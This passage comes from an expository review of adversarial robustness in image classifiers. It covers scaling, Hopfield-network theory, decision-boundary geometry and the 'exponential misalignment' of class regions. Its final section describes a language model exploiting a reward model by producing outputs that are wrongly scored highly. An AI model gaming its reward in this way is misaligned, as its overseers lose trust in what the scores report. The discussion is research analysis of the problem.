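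If the diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as is common in this work, the generated images contain no new evidence about the classes. They reflect how the diffusion model interpolates between the real images and extrapolates beyond them. Training on them passes the diffusion model's inductive bias to the classifier, which needs much less compute per prediction than the diffusion model would if used as a classifier.

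Network size and training time had smaller effects. After 2,000 passes through the data, ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and the larger ViT-L/2 reached 72.2%. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 passes raised its accuracy to 72.5%, and training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 raised its accuracy to the 75.0% in the table. Architecture mattered little at this level, since a WideResNet with three times as many parameters as ViT-B/2 scored 70.7%.

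The choice of optimiser had almost no effect on a smaller WideResNet, which scored 67.3% with SGD and 67.4% with Lion, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount. But ViT-B/2's accuracy on unaltered images was 75% with SGD and 94% with Lion. Yan and colleagues had found SGD the best of the optimisers they tried on transformers, so optimiser rankings depend heavily on the other training settings.

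Scale without adversarial training helps against a different kind of change. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on visible alterations such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. On average, the share of correctly classified images that these alterations turned into errors followed

error share = 55.5 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images)

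in percentage points. This gives about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. Halving the second figure would take roughly 4,000 times more images. A tenfold increase in network size went with a larger drop, of 13.4 points, but the larger networks also tended to have more training data, and these two figures don't separate the effects.

The quality of the data mattered too. DINOv2, which is trained without labels on a curated set of images, had the lowest error share, at 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much web data had slightly higher shares.

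Six participants sorted masked photographs into ten classes with over 93% accuracy at every mask strength, while most of the five networks often did much worse even with the faintest mask. None of these alterations was found by a worst-case search against a particular network, so the results provide little evidence about the robust radius.

### A theory based on stored patterns

There is some theory on how a network's capacity could affect its robustness. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, studies dense Hopfield networks, which store patterns as lists of +1 and −1 values. Such a network gives an input a low energy if it matches a stored pattern. Leaving out constants, the energy is

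−(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Mᵖ)

where m₁ to m_M measure how well the input matches each of the M patterns, with 1 for a perfect match, and p is called the interaction order. The original Hopfield network has p = 2.

A higher p gives one strong match more weight relative to many weak ones. Suppose an input has a match of 0.5 with one pattern and 0.1 with each of 20 others. At p = 2, the strong match contributes 0.25 and the weak ones 0.2 in total. At p = 4, the strong match contributes 0.0625 and the weak ones 0.002 in total. An attacker who slightly improves many weak matches gains much less at the higher p. The polynomial ReLU protected clustered data in the same way. A higher p also increases capacity, since a network with N units can store a number of random patterns proportional to Nᵖ⁻¹.

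Krotov and Hopfield's earlier experiments found two regimes in such networks. In one, the network stores prototypes that resemble whole examples, and in the other it stores features that each match an example only weakly. The prototype regime was much more robust to attack. Thériault analyses a "student" network that learns from examples generated by a "teacher" network with a known pattern. He derives an exact formula for the student's adversarial robustness in the limit where the student has no random noise, which helps explain why robustness changes with p. A student with a higher p than its teacher tolerates much more noise in the examples.

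These results concern the interaction order, not the number of units. Larger image classifiers might become more robust for a similar reason if they used their extra capacity to store prototypes, but the theory does not show that they use it this way.

### The boundary around a photograph

If scale supplied a better prior, better networks would have decision boundaries farther from photographs after ordinary training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), using two ResNets of different size and accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest change that reached the boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random combinations of these directions and measured how sharply the boundary curved.

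The boundary stayed close in all of these directions. In ordinarily trained networks, the change needed to cross it was too small to notice even in the fiftieth direction. The distance to the boundary also grew smoothly with each added direction. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' early idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, and it fits better with a boundary that runs close to the image across a large region.

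Training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from test images and made it flatter, although the changes still became visible only from about the twentieth direction. Near test images, a robust boundary therefore looks simpler than a fragile one, even though robust training needs larger networks.

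The main comparison covers only two networks from one family, and its search finds small adversarial changes that may not be the smallest possible. Still, the comparison suggests that a more accurate network of the same kind does not learn a more robust boundary unless it is trained for robustness.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond the neighbourhood of photographs and asked how much of the whole input space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set

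{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

where D is the number of colour values in an image. The set contains every possible image to which the network gives class c a probability above p₀, usually 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that increases the probability of the class, keep every colour value between 0 and 1, and stop once the probability passes p₀.

They measure the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio is

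(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

The other measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension d, the probability that this ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. With d = 10, the ratio exceeds 1.1 for about 39% of samples, while with d = 500 it practically never does. In high dimensions, this measure gives only a lower bound on d, because an accurate estimate would need exponentially many samples.

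For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues applied the same measures to real photographs of each class, which stand in for the human concept. These are the participation ratios:

| Network and images | Colour values | Network's set | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

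The second measure gave at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for the photographs. For CLIP, the set contains images whose similarity to a text prompt is at least 0.6. A meaningless string of letters gave a set of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both sets looked like noise. But real photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to simple prompts, so CLIP's set probably leaves out most of the photographs in the comparison.

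Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They propose it as the origin of adversarial examples, because if the "cat" set nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it.

They support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d. Each dimension that the set lacks adds 1/6 to the average squared distance from a random point. With 3,072 colour values, the average squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even then, the distance is about 7, four times the l2 length of the largest change in the standard l-infinity test. The model therefore shows the direction of the effect but does not explain why changes too small to see are enough.

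The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and random points lay farther from those sets. ImageNet networks showed a similar pattern. In a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class. In one with 71%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples from these three sets looked like the animals.

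Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will remain until training reduces the dimension of these sets to roughly that of human concepts.

### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation across 18 networks cannot show that lower dimension makes a network robust. Nearly all the robust networks had adversarial training, which could have lowered the dimension and increased the robust radius separately. None had been trained to reduce the dimension directly. A much stronger test would be to train a network to do that, without adversarial examples, and then attack it.

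Part of the relationship also comes from the sampling method. Each search stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network this takes only a tiny step, so the samples are almost the same as the random noise they started from, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how close the boundary is to random noise.

When the robust networks classify a test image correctly, they usually give its label a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the 90% threshold excludes most of these images. Multiplying a network's class scores by a large constant would make it more confident and enlarge its high-confidence sets without changing any label or robust radius.

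Robustness does not require low dimension in every task either. Suppose the first of 3,072 values is always 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the remaining values are irrelevant. A classifier that uses only the first value, with its boundary at 0.5, is as robust as possible, but each of its sets covers a large part of the cube and has nearly full dimension. Photographs have no such value, so low dimension may still be necessary for them, but that claim needs support from experiments.

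Under ordinary training, the learner's inductive bias determines the labels of inputs far from any data. Large networks, including CLIP, confidently assign noise to familiar classes. Adversarial training reduces this tendency, even on inputs far from the images it uses, but does not remove it.

### Robustness as sample efficiency

A debate among AI safety researchers about reward models offers another way to think about what a better prior would do. Reward models learn from human ratings to score a language model's outputs. The language model then trains to get high scores and may find adversarial examples, which are outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. But if people keep rating new outputs, they will see these mistakes and correct them.

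On this view, poor robustness is poor sample efficiency, and a fragile reward model just needs more corrections. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so the problem should shrink as models improve. Likewise, an image classifier would need fewer adversarial examples if its prior helped it generalise well from each correction, just as knowing the right direction in advance reduces the number of examples needed in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem.

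The argument depends on how far each correction generalises. Suppose each correction fixes the wrong labels in a box half as wide as the region in every dimension. Covering a region of 20 dimensions takes about a million such boxes, but one of 250 dimensions, the average for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, takes about 10⁷⁵. A learner that needs a separate correction for each box will never finish, however little compute each correction takes.

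Critics reply that adversarial training may fix only the cases it covers. Networks are still vulnerable after practical amounts of it, and the critics see no reason why occasional human corrections would work better. Adversarial training also needs a correct label for every altered input. A slightly altered photograph can keep its original label, but someone has to judge each unusual output from a language model.

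Zimmerli and colleagues' experiments support both sides. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks then coped with masks of new shapes, so they had learned more than the individual cases, but their robustness did not carry over to new colours. Schott and colleagues had found a similar limit with images of digits, where training against l-infinity attacks did not protect against l2 changes.
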